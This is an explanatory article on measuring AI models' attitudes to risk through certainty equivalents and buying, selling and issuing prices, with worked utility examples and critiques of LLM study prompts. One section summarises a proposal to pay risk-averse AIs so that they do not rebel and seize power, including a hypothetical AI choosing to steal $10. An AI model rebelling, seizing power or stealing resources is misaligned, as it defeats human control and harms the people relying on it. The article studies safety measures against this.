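# Measuring the risk preferences of AI models with buying and selling prices

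## What the price of a gamble shows about attitude to risk

An agent's attitude to risk is its willingness to take an uncertain payoff in place of a certain one. Economists and psychologists often measure it by the price an agent puts on a gamble, or lottery, which is a set of payoffs with stated probabilities. The price is the sum of money the agent would accept in place of the gamble. The method was developed on people, but researchers now use it on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, because a model can answer the same questions in text.

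A gamble that pays $100 or nothing with equal probability has an expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities, of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. If the least an agent would accept in exchange for the gamble is a sure $38, then $38 is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it finds exactly as good as the gamble, given the wealth it already has. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Here it is $12, the amount the agent gives up on average to avoid the uncertainty. An agent with a positive risk premium is risk-averse, one that prices the gamble at exactly $50 is risk-neutral, and one that wants more than $50 for it is risk-seeking.

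### Two explanations of one price

In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, the $12 comes from the shape of the agent's utility function. This function assigns a number u(w) to each level of wealth w, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average u. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, a gamble's average utility is lower than the utility of receiving its expected value for certain, so the agent values the gamble the same as a sure sum smaller than that expected value.

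One convenient function of this kind is u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw). It has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that an agent with this function makes the same choices among gambles however rich it is. The coefficient α sets the degree of risk aversion. With α = 0.01 and a starting wealth of zero, $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 0.632. The even gamble therefore has an average utility of 0.316. A sure $37.99 has the same utility, so an agent with this function would give the $38 answer.

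So would agents of a quite different kind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, allowed for a second source of risk aversion: people may treat a probability of 50% as if it counted for less than half. In their theory a simple gamble that pays x with probability p is worth w(p) × v(x), where v is the value of the gain and w is a weighting function that turns probabilities into decision weights. They used the form

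w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. When γ is less than 1, small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones get too little.

Another agent might value every dollar equally but give the even chance a weight of 0.38. It would also price the gamble at $38, so this price can't distinguish it from the CARA agent. The two agents do price a second gamble differently. This one pays $100 with a probability of 5%, so its expected value is $5. The CARA agent prices it at $3.21 and again looks risk-averse. For the weighting agent, a weight of 0.38 on the even chance corresponds to γ = 0.54, which puts a weight of about 0.15 on the 5% chance, so its price is about $15. With the same preferences as before, it now looks strongly risk-seeking.

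People's answers look more like the weighting agent's. Tversky and Kahneman presented 25 graduate students with a range of gambles, and the median certainty equivalents for a chance of winning $100 were as follows.

| Chance of winning $100 | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 |

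The same students who gave up $14 of expected value on the even gamble wanted nearly three times the expected value for the 5% gamble. When Tversky and Kahneman fitted their functions to each student's answers, the median γ for gains was 0.61 and the median value function was x^0.88, which is only slightly curved. For the even gamble, that curvature alone would give a price of about $45, the weighting alone about $42, and the two together about $37. The fit is worse for the 5% gamble, where the two together give about $10 and the observed price was $14, but $10 is still a risk-seeking price.

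A study has to vary the probabilities to separate curvature from weighting, and work on language models has often not done so. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used only even chances, which they list as a limitation. They also note that someone who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may dislike the risk or may have no use for a large sum. Expected utility theory represents both by the curvature of u. Mikaelson and colleagues treat them as distinct but did not try to separate them.

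### How to obtain the price

The plainest method is to ask for a number, but a stated number may be careless or strategic. Experimenters have two standard remedies.

A price list has the agent choose between the gamble and a series of rising sure amounts, instead of asking it for a price. If the sure amounts run from $10 to $90 in steps of $10, the agent with the $38 certainty equivalent takes the even gamble over $30 but prefers a sure $40, so its certainty equivalent lies between those amounts. A second list running from $31 to $39 narrows the range to between $37 and $38. Tversky and Kahneman used a similar method. A computer showed participants seven sure amounts spread between the gamble's best and worst outcomes, then seven more in the region where they had switched. It took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected as the certainty equivalent. If a participant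 accepted a sum lower than one already refused, the computer showed the problem again.

Mikaelson and colleagues applied the same idea to models. In one of their tasks, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing (tokens are a made-up currency) and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each of the eleven choices 50 times because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens but takes the sure amount when it is 10, where the two options tie, gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. A result of 9.5 therefore indicates risk neutrality, even though the gamble's expected value is 10. Their risk premium also has the opposite sign from the one defined above. They subtract the expected value from the certainty equivalent and divide by the expected value, so the agent with the $38 price would score −24%.

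The other remedy still asks the agent for a price, but gives it an incentive to answer truthfully. It comes from *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) and is called the BDM mechanism after their initials. The experimenter gives the agent the even gamble and asks for the lowest price at which it would sell, then draws a price at random, say between $0 and $100. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the agent sells at the drawn price. Otherwise it keeps the gamble and plays it.

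The stated price affects whether the agent sells but not the price it receives, so misstating it cannot help. Suppose the agent values the gamble at $38 but states $50. If the draw is $45, it keeps a gamble it values at $38 when it could have had $45. If it states $25 instead and the draw is $30, it must accept $30 for a gamble it values at $38. Any draw that isn't between the true and stated prices gives the same result as an honest answer. The buyer's version works the same way, with the agent paying the drawn price whenever its bid is higher. Under expected utility theory, however, the most an agent would pay for a gamble can differ from the least it would accept for it.

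The penalty for a wrong answer is small, though. With every price from $0 to $100 equally likely, overstating by $12 costs the agent about 72 cents on average, which may not be enough to make anyone think hard. The argument also assumes that the agent judges each possible draw separately, and an agent that distorts probabilities may not. A language model usually receives no payment. It is only given the rule in its prompt, and the rule affects its answer only if the model treats the described payoffs as a reason to answer one way or another. The lack of real money may matter less than it seems, at least for people. Tversky and Kahneman paid their participants a flat fee because, in their experience, paying by results had made little difference to choices of this kind.

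### Why ask a language model

The practical reason to measure a model's risk preferences is that AI agents now make decisions under uncertainty for other people. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that an agent serves its user badly if it takes more or less risk than the user wants. Their example is a risk-neutral fund manager who tries a model on a small sum before giving it the whole portfolio. If the model becomes more cautious with larger sums, the trial won't show how cautious it will be with the portfolio.

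The philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026) give a more ambitious reason in *Risk-Averse AIs*. They worry that misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might try to seize power. They propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and then paying them. A misaligned AI that got nothing for cooperating would have little to lose by rebelling, but if it were risk-averse and offered a modest payment that it would probably receive, it should prefer that to a small chance of gaining everything.

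The main example uses the CARA function with α = 0.01. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it resources worth some arbitrarily large number of dollars, and failure would leave it with $0. It thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that humans will pay the promised sum x and a 49% chance that they will break the promise and pay nothing.

CARA utility never rises above 1, however large the prize. Rebellion is therefore worth at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). The AI cooperates if the second figure is larger, which requires exp(−0.01x) to be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. That gives x > 100 × ln 51, about $393.18, and Thornley and MacAskill put the necessary offer at about $394. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future payments at 10% a year, it comes to a wage of about 10 cents a day. In general, if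 p is the AI's probability of being paid and q its probability of successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q)).

No offer works unless p is greater than q, and the authors accept that such deals would fail with an AI nearly certain of success. Utility must also have a ceiling, because if it rose without limit, some prize would always be large enough to outweigh any payment. In the extreme case, a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would need a promise of more than half the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely.

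### Why the offer depends on the measurement

The coefficient α is in the denominator of that formula, so if the true α is a tenth of the assumed one, the necessary offer is ten times larger. The same α determines the price of the $100 gamble, and we can compare that price with the necessary offer using the 50% and 51% from the example.

| α | Certainty equivalent of the $100 gamble | Offer needed |
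|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $6.93 | $39 |
| 0.01 | $37.99 | $393 |
| 0.001 | $48.75 | $3,932 |
| 0.0001 | $49.88 | $39,318 |
| 0.000001 | $50.00 | $3.93 million |

In the lower rows, an AI that prices the $100 gamble at $50 to the nearest dollar might need about $10,000, several million, or half the universe, and that price does not show which. Thornley and MacAskill discuss the AI in the bottom row. It is close to risk-neutral about sums around $1,000, since it is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, yet it still prefers a few million dollars to a gamble on world domination. To detect its risk aversion, a researcher would have to ask about much larger stakes.

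They suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as insurance against misjudging the AI. An offer of $394,000 would be enough to get AIs with α as low as about 0.00001 to cooperate. But a larger payment only protects against overestimating the AI's risk aversion. In their example, an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Under the CARA formula, an AI makes this choice if α exceeds about 0.07, which corresponds to a price below $10 for the $100 gamble. Offering it more money would not change its choice, because a 51% chance of any sum has a utility of at most 0.51, and the theft has a higher utility. Only greater confidence that humans will pay could lead it to cooperate.

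A single α may not describe an existing model at every scale. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models even gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, each paying half as much or half as much again as its expected value. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, gave up about 5% of the expected value at the bottom of the range and roughly 15% at the top. A CARA agent that gave up 5% on the $10 gamble would have an α of about 0.04, and it would give up almost 50% on the $10 million gamble, pricing it barely above its worst outcome. To match the 15% that Opus 5 gave up there, α would have to be about 0.00000013. Putting those two values into the formula for the offer gives about $100 and about $30 million. These were hypothetical choices in a described game, so neither figure should be taken as what Opus 5 would demand, but they suggest that a coefficient measured at one scale is a poor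 guide to choices at another.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA preferences as a target for training, and do not claim that current AIs have them. They expect training to produce a loose approximation at best, and they are seriously concerned that risk aversion learned on small gambles may not carry over to enormous ones. Experiments on such training have begun. One of the first steps they ask AI companies to take is to measure how risk-averse their models already are.

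### Whose money is at stake

The α in the offer formula describes the AI's attitude to its own resources, but its answer to a question about a gamble can easily reflect something else.

One such thing is the model's judgement about what a user should do. The right price for a user depends on the user's wealth, obligations and tastes, so a model could be indifferent to risk on its own account and still give cautious advice to a pensioner. A model could also be risk-averse on its own account and closer to risk-neutral when acting for a user. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of hedge-fund traders. Most are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers design their pay so that they trade the fund's money in a way closer to risk-neutral. Thornley and MacAskill think payments to AIs could work similarly, and rely on this to argue that a risk-averse AI would still be useful. They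 also argue that such an AI need not work less hard as it grows richer. Differences in utility describe preferences between gambles and imply nothing about how hard an agent will work for its next dollar.

Some models answer differently depending on who benefits. In the token task, Mikaelson and colleagues told models that they were choosing for themselves, for a human or for another AI, and in the last two cases asked them to estimate what the beneficiary would prefer. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 tokens for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave 9.60, 7.76 and 9.18. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, gave the risk-neutral 9.50 in all three cases. Five of the nine models distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for anyone else. Testing Kimi K3 only on a human's tokens would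 therefore have shown marked risk aversion, which it does not show when choosing for itself.

The other possibility is that the model is imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people being careful with money and the published results of experiments like Tversky and Kahneman's. A model that prices the even gamble at $36 may be repeating what a person would typically say. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest imitation as one possible reason why several models grow more cautious as stakes rise, since people do the same in experiments with real payoffs. They also consider that later training may have taught the models to be careful when a decision has large consequences, and say they are uncertain which explanation is right.

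## Certainty equivalent, buying price and selling price

A question about a gamble can specify whose money is at stake without specifying which price is wanted. The selling price is the least an agent would accept to give up the gamble, and the buying price is the most it would pay to get it. Both are $38 for the CARA agent with α = 0.01, but any other risk-averse utility function gives different buying and selling prices for at least some gambles, even if the agent is consistent and has no special attachment to what it owns.

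### An equation for each price

Let w be the agent's wealth apart from the gamble, X the gamble's payoff, and E the expected value operator. What to include in w is partly a choice. *Risk-Averse AIs* counts an AI's net worth plus the present value of its future payments. In an experiment, the obvious candidate is the stated wealth, which is the amount of money the model has according to the prompt.

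The selling price S, or willingness to accept (WTA), is the least an agent who owns the gamble would take to give it up. If the agent keeps the gamble, it ends up with w + X. If it sells, it ends up with w + S. At the lowest acceptable price, selling is exactly as good as keeping:

u(w + S) = E u(w + X).

The buying price B, or willingness to pay (WTP), is the most an agent without the gamble would pay to get it. An agent that buys ends up with w + X − B, and one that declines still has w, so

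u(w) = E u(w + X − B).

Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, writes both prices this way and credits the concepts to Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* (1968). He also proves that both prices lie between the gamble's worst payoff and its expected value for a risk-averse agent, so both are below $50 for the even gamble.

The equation for S also defines the certainty equivalent at wealth w. An agent that chooses between the gamble and a sure amount c compares E u(w + X) with u(w + c), and it switches to the sure amount when c reaches S. A price list of such choices therefore measures the selling price, even though the agent never owned the gamble. In expected utility theory, ownership makes no difference here because only final amounts of money matter.

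The buying price is a certainty equivalent too, but for a poorer agent. Write v for w − B, the cash that a buyer has left after paying. Substituting v into the buying equation gives

u(v + B) = E u(v + X),

which is the selling equation for an agent with wealth v. So B is the selling price of an agent with wealth w − B. Once the buyer has paid its highest price, it owns the gamble and has w − B in cash, and it would be just as happy to hand the gamble back for what it paid. Lewandowski proves this along with its mirror image, that S is the buying price of an agent with wealth w + S.

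### Why wealth separates the two prices

If B is a selling price at a lower level of wealth, the two prices can differ only if the selling price changes with wealth. The classic treatment of that question is by Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. His measure of risk aversion at a given wealth is

r(w) = −u''(w) / u'(w),

where u' is the slope of the utility function and u'' is the rate at which the slope changes. On its own, u'' is no good as a measure, because doubling every utility doubles u'' without changing a single choice. Dividing by u' removes the arbitrary scale.

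A set of notes on the article, *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), gives the derivation and also warns against confusing the cash equivalent, which is S, with the bid price, which is B. Take a small gamble with an average payoff of zero and a variance of σ². Its risk premium π satisfies u(w − π) = E u(w + X). The left side is roughly u(w) − π u'(w). The right side is roughly u(w) + ½σ² u''(w), since the average payoff is zero and the average squared payoff is σ². Equating them gives

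π ≈ ½ σ² r(w).

The even gamble pays $50 more or $50 less than its average, so its variance is 50², or 2,500. With r = 0.01, the formula gives a risk premium of $12.50. The CARA agent's exact premium is $12.01, so the approximation is decent even for a gamble this large.

For CARA utility, r(w) equals α at every level of wealth, and the selling price has an exact formula. An exponential of a sum splits into a product, so

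E exp(−α(w + X)) = exp(−αw) × E exp(−αX).

The factor exp(−αw) appears on both sides of the selling equation and cancels, which leaves

S = −(1/α) × ln E exp(−αX).

This formula does not contain wealth, so an agent with w − B in cash has the same selling price as an agent with w. Since B is the selling price at w − B, B equals S. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with α = 0.01 to define the behaviour to be trained into language models.

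Lewandowski proves the converse, that a risk-averse agent whose two prices are equal for every gamble at every wealth must have a CARA utility function. A single clear difference between the prices shows that an expected utility maximiser is not a CARA agent, but equal prices for one gamble are much weaker evidence that it is one.

Now suppose that risk aversion falls as wealth rises. Pratt showed that the risk premium for a given gamble then falls too, a result that Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, restate in terms of the cash equivalent. The selling price is the expected value minus the risk premium, so it must rise with wealth. If B is positive, w − B is less than w, and writing S(w) for the selling price at wealth w,

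B = S(w − B) < S(w).

The owner asks more than the buyer offers because the owner is richer, with the same cash plus the gamble. *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory* (Lewandowski, 2014) reports that people usually become less risk-averse as their wealth grows, and concludes that under expected utility theory a gap between the prices can come only from such wealth effects. If people or models show a gap larger than their wealth can explain, the explanation must come from outside this theory.

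### The even gamble at a wealth of $100

Logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln(w), is a standard case of risk aversion that falls with wealth. Its slope is 1/w, which changes at a rate of −1/w², so r(w) = 1/w. At a wealth of $100, r(w) is 0.01, the same as the α of the CARA agent.

An owner with $100 in cash ends up with $200 or $100 if it keeps the even gamble. Its selling price satisfies

ln(100 + S) = ½ ln 200 + ½ ln 100.

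So 100 + S is the square root of 200 × 100, or 141.42, and S is $41.42.

A buyer with $100 ends up with 200 − B or 100 − B. Its buying price satisfies

(200 − B) × (100 − B) = 100²,

or B² − 300B + 10,000 = 0. The solutions are $38.20 and $261.80, and the agent has only $100, so B is $38.20. The result agrees with the rule about poorer agents. After paying, the buyer has $61.80 and the gamble, so it will end up with $161.80 or $61.80. The square root of their product is 100, which means that an owner with $61.80 in cash would sell for exactly $38.20.

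The CARA agent's price is $37.99 whether it is buying or selling. The two agents' buying prices are 21 cents apart and both round to $38, so if the agents answer in whole dollars, only their selling prices, $38 and $41, distinguish them.

Pratt's approximation shows why the two agents' selling prices differ while their buying prices are almost the same. It applies to a gamble with an average payoff of zero, so we have to take r at the agent's expected wealth while it holds the gamble. For the owner that is $150, where logarithmic utility gives r = 1/150 and a risk premium of about $8.33. For the buyer it is $111.80, because it has already paid for the gamble, and the premium is about $11.18. The exact premiums are $8.58 and $11.80. The buyer's expected wealth is close to $100, where the two agents are equally risk-averse, so its buying price is close to the CARA agent's.

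The difference between the two prices also means that the logarithmic agent with $100 would choose the gamble over a sure $40 if offered either as a gift, but would refuse to pay $40 for the gamble. These decisions are consistent, because the first compares positions in which the agent has received something, and the second compares buying the gamble with staying at $100. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the choice of a sure $40 over this gamble as its example of risk-averse behaviour in the AIs it recommends. The logarithmic agent is also risk-averse, but at this wealth it would choose the gamble.

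The choice of price can even determine which of two agents looks more risk-averse. For a 90% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $90, the CARA agent's buying and selling prices are both $84.14. The logarithmic agent with $100 would pay at most $80.25 for the gamble but would sell it for no less than $86.61. It therefore looks more risk-averse than the CARA agent if a researcher asks only for buying prices, and less risk-averse if the researcher asks only for selling prices. Lewandowski (2013) proves that the two prices rank agents in the same order when gambles are small enough and risk aversion does not increase with wealth, so a study that has only buying prices can still compare agents under those conditions. The result does not cover this example because a $100 prize is large for an agent that has $100.

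The buying price has the advantage that adding a fixed amount to every payoff of a gamble raises it by exactly that amount, whatever the utility function, because the agent pays the extra sum and is certain to get it back. Lewandowski calls this the delta property and shows that selling prices have it only under CARA. Adding $20 to both payoffs of the even gamble raises the logarithmic agent's buying price by $20, to $58.20. It raises the selling price by $21.06, to $62.48, because the sure $20 makes an owner richer and so slightly less risk-averse.

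The same property gives the buying price of a gamble the agent does not want. If both payoffs are reduced by $50, the agent wins or loses $50, and the logarithmic agent's buying price falls to $38.20 − $50, or −$11.80. It would take the gamble only if paid at least $11.80. An owner with $100 in cash would pay up to $13.40 to get rid of the gamble, so its selling price is −$13.40, which is lower than the buying price. The wealth effect is reversed because a buyer with a negative price receives money and becomes richer. This is why S exceeds B only when B is positive.

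### Two meanings of "sell"

Suppose a prompt reads, "At what price would you sell a gamble that pays $100 or nothing with equal probability?" The researcher has in mind an owner who gives up a ticket. But people also sell gambles that they do not own. A bookmaker sells a bet and an insurer sells a policy, and in each case the seller takes money now and promises to pay later if some event occurs. A model that reads the question this way will give its issuing price I, the least it would take to promise someone else the gamble's payoff. That price satisfies

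u(w) = E u(w + I − X).

For the CARA agent wealth cancels again, and

I = (1/α) × ln E exp(αX) = 100 × ln(0.5e + 0.5) = $62.01.

The same agent that would give up its own ticket for $38 wants $62 to issue one, although its attitude to risk is the same in both cases. It would pay $12.01 to avoid a swing of $50 either side of the average. When it owns or buys a ticket, it receives $50 on average, so its price is $12.01 below $50, and when it issues a ticket, it pays out $50 on average, so its price is $12.01 above $50.

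Escaping a loss has the same structure. If the agent faces an even chance of losing $100, the most it would pay to be free of the risk is the sum P that satisfies

u(w − P) = E u(w − X).

For the CARA agent, P is also $62.01. The logarithmic agent would issue the gamble for $61.80, but with exactly $100 in cash it would pay any amount less than $100 to avoid an even chance of losing everything, because its utility falls without limit as its wealth approaches zero. When it issues the gamble, the fee keeps its wealth above zero even if it loses.

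A researcher who mistook an issuing price for a selling price could wrongly conclude that the agent has a large price gap and that it likes risk. The CARA agent's true gap is zero, but it would appear to buy at $38 and sell at $62. That ratio of 1.6 is not far from the average of 2.1 that Lewandowski (2014) cites for lotteries in experiments on people. The agent would also appear to like risk, because an owner who won't sell the even gamble for less than $62 values it above its expected value. Under the CARA formula, a selling price of $62 corresponds to an α of −0.01, which is the agent's true α with the sign reversed.

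The error is proportionally larger when the chance of winning is small. For a 5% chance of $100, the CARA agent has a buying price of $3.21 and an issuing price of $8.24, so the apparent ratio is 2.6.

The even gamble allows a partial check. An agent that buys it at B has an equal chance of gaining 100 − B or losing B. An agent that issues it at I has an equal chance of gaining I or losing 100 − I. These positions are the same when I = 100 − B, so for any expected utility maximiser at a given wealth, the buying and issuing prices add up to $100. If a model offers $38 as a buyer and asks $62 as a "seller", there is a serious possibility that it misread selling as issuing. It might also ask a high price simply because it owns the ticket. Asking the model how much money it would have after the sale for each outcome of the coin toss would help to separate these explanations, because an owner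 who has sold its ticket has the same amount either way.

### Wordings that fix the price

The table below gives a question for each price. Each question follows the same opening: "You have $100 in cash. A ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails." The last two columns show the two agents' answers.

| Price | Question | CARA, α = 0.01 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
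| Certainty equivalent, from choices | "You can have either the ticket or a sure $40, free of charge. Which do you choose?" (Repeat with other sure amounts.) | Switches at $37.99 | Switches at $41.42 |
| Selling price | "You also own the ticket. What is the smallest sum you would accept to give it up?" | $37.99 | $41.42 |
| Buying price | "You do not own the ticket. What is the largest sum you would pay for it? The price comes out of your $100, and you do not get it back if the ticket wins." | $37.99 | $38.20 |
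| Issuing price | "You do not own the ticket. Someone wants you to promise to pay them whatever it pays, out of your own money. What is the smallest sum you would take now to make that promise?" | $62.01 | $61.80 |
| Price of escaping a loss | "You do not own the ticket. You must pay $100 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. What is the largest sum you would pay now to be free of this obligation?" | $62.01 | Any sum below $100 |

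The last sentence of the buying question closes another gap. In ordinary betting talk, "win $100" often means a profit of $100 on top of the returned stake. An agent that understands the offer in this way loses its payment only if the coin lands tails, so its highest price satisfies

u(w) = ½ u(w + 100) + ½ u(w − B).

The CARA agent would then offer $48.99 and the logarithmic agent $50. A researcher who assumed that an agent forfeited the stake whether it won or lost would conclude that both were close to risk-neutral. A truly risk-neutral agent would offer the full $100, and the same researcher would conclude that it was extremely risk-seeking.

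### Labels and prompts in studies of language models

Research on language models does not always distinguish between these prices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to make a model more or less willing to take risks by editing its internal activity. One of their measures of the model's preferences was what they call the certainty equivalent, which they define as the sure amount someone will accept in place of a gamble. That is the definition of S. But the prompt in their appendix tells the model that it starts with $100 in capital and asks for "the maximum dollar amount" it would pay to take part, so the answer is a buying price at a wealth of $100.

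Using the buying price in place of the certainty equivalent is harmless for some purposes. If an expected utility maximiser is averse to risk at every wealth, both its buying price and its certainty equivalent are below the expected value, so either one shows that the agent is risk-averse. The prompt also specifies the agent's starting wealth, which is needed to work out how an agent with wealth effects should answer.

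The prompt would misstate a logarithmic agent's degree of risk aversion, by an amount that depends on the gamble. Zhu and colleagues' gambles pay $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. On an even chance of $100, the prompt would produce a risk premium of $11.80, compared with $8.58 from the certainty equivalent. On a 90% chance, the figures would be $9.75 and $3.39, so the agent would look almost three times as cautious as it is. Zhu and colleagues normalised the answers across gambles and used them to find a direction in which to push the model, so they had less need of the correct dollar level than a study that estimates α. But normalising would not completely remove an error that varies between gambles. The prompt also describes a chance "to win $100" without specifying whether the model gets its payment back.

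Other studies avoid the problem by asking for choices. Tversky and Kahneman offer students sure amounts, and Mikaelson and colleagues use a token task. Both present the gamble and the sure amount as alternative gains, so both measure S. Dhoot and colleagues also use choices, but many are between two gambles. In one item, the model has $70,000 in a bank account to spend as it likes. It is told to choose between two gambles according to its own preferences. One gives it an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and the other a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With either gamble, it otherwise loses $70,000.

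The CARA agent that they aim for takes the smaller chance of the loss, whatever its bank balance. That makes the answers easy to score. Such an agent would also give the same buying price and selling price, so comparing a trained model's two prices would be one way to test whether it behaves like this. A logarithmic agent could not ignore the balance in this item. Either option might leave it with nothing, so it would give up almost the whole $70,000 to avoid either one.

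## How stated wealth changes the price

If a prompt gives the model $1,000 instead of $100, the effect on its price for the same gamble should depend on its kind of risk aversion. A risk-neutral agent prices the even chance of $100 at $50 whatever its wealth, and a CARA agent's price doesn't depend on wealth either. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), r(w) = ρ/w for some constant ρ, so an agent with ten times the wealth has a tenth of the absolute risk aversion. The utility function is w^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), or ln(w) when ρ is 1. If the agent's wealth and all the payoffs grow tenfold, its prices grow tenfold too. If only its wealth grows, its price for the gamble rises towards the expected value.

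### The even gamble at a wealth of $1,000

An owner of a 50% chance to win $100 who has logarithmic utility and $1,000 in cash would sell it for at least √(1,100 × 1,000) − 1,000, or $48.81. A buyer with the same utility and cash would pay at most B, where (1,100 − B) × (1,000 − B) = 1,000², which gives $48.75.

| Wealth | CARA, α = 0.01 (both prices) | Logarithmic, buying | Logarithmic, selling | Risk-neutral (both prices) |
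|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $37.99 | $38.20 | $41.42 | $50 |
| $1,000 | $37.99 | $48.75 | $48.81 | $50 |
| $10,000 | $37.99 | $49.88 | $49.88 | $50 |

Varying stated wealth can distinguish agents that a single price can't. With $100, the CARA and logarithmic agents offer the same whole-dollar buying price, but with $1,000 their offers are $11 apart. A larger balance is not always more informative, because a logarithmic agent with $10,000 gives a price only 12 cents from the risk-neutral one. Identifying the type of agent takes at least two balances. For example, a selling price of $38 at a wealth of $1,000 fits both the CARA agent and a CRRA agent with ρ of about 10.4. With $10,000, the CRRA agent would ask about $48.70, while the CARA agent would still ask $38.

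The table also shows that wealth can explain only a small price gap. The logarithmic agent's gap is $3.22 at a wealth of $100 and 6 cents at $1,000. The gap at $1,000 is small because the buyer is poorer than the owner only by the price it pays, about $49, and each extra dollar of wealth raises the selling price by only about a tenth of a cent. Even the much more risk-averse agent with ρ = 10.4 has a gap of only 42 cents. A logarithmic agent would ask 2.1 times what it would pay, the average ratio that Lewandowski cites for people, only if its wealth were about $15.

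### Rabin's calibration argument

These calculations all assume that utility depends on total wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin argued that this assumption cannot explain why people dislike small gambles. He published a theorem supporting this argument in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) and explained the reasoning in a companion chapter, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000).

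Suppose an agent would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any wealth W. We assume only that its utility U rises with wealth and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

1. The refusal means that U(W + 11) − U(W) ≤ U(W) − U(W − 10). The 11 dollars above W add no more utility than the 10 dollars below it, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much.
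2. The agent would also refuse at W + 11, at W + 22 and so on, so a dollar in each block is worth on average at most 10/11 of a dollar in the block below. The 220th dollar above W is worth at most 3/20 as much as a dollar just below W, and the 880th at most 1/2,000.
3. Let a be the average value of a dollar in the block just below W. All possible gains together are then worth at most 11a × (10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 110a.
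4. Below W, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it. Losing eight blocks, or $88, costs at least 11a × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), about 126a.

The loss of $88 outweighs any gain, so the agent must refuse an even chance of losing $88 or winning any sum. Rabin lists similar results with rounder figures. For example, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also refuse to risk $2,000 at the same odds, whatever the prize. He thinks many people would turn down the small bet but nobody would turn down the large one, so he concludes that people dislike the small bet for some other reason.

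Refusing a small bet can imply refusing a very favorable large one even if the person refuses the small bet only below some level of wealth. If a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Logarithmic utility does not have this implication because an agent with it does not refuse the small bet over a wide enough range of wealth. For example, such an agent refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 only if its wealth is below $110.

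The same steps apply to the price of the $100 gamble. An agent that will not pay $40 for it is refusing an even chance of losing $40 or gaining $60. If an expected utility maximiser refuses at every level of wealth, each additional $60 must be worth at most two-thirds as much to it as the previous $60. It must then refuse any even bet that risks $120, however large the prize. So a model that offers $38 whatever its stated wealth is either extremely averse to larger risks or not maximising the expected utility of wealth.

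The CARA agent with α = 0.01 is extremely risk-averse. At every wealth, it refuses an even bet to lose $10 or gain $11, and it refuses any even bet that risks $70 or more, however large the possible gain. Rabin would call this absurd in a person, but the payments proposed in *Risk-Averse AIs* depend on it. Thornley and MacAskill concede there that an AI which prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of universal domination might seem a little silly, but they reply that an AI's attitudes to risk don't have to seem sensible to us.

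### Utility of changes in wealth

Rabin's explanation is loss aversion. If people judge outcomes as gains and losses relative to their current wealth, and give losses more weight, they can refuse a small bet at every level of wealth and still value large sums. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, reply that expected utility theory already allows this. Its axioms specify how to combine the utilities of prizes, but not whether a prize is a final level of wealth or a change in wealth. They call the version that uses changes in wealth the expected utility of income.

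Step 2 of Rabin's argument fails in this version. Someone who refuses the bet at W + 11 is refusing the same loss of $10 and gain of $11, so the refusal gives no new information about the utility function. Cox and Sadiraj give an example in which the utility of an income y is y^0.9 if y is at least 1 and 0.1 + 0.9y if it is less. An agent with this function turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every wealth, because it would need a gain of about $149 to accept. But it would accept an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412.

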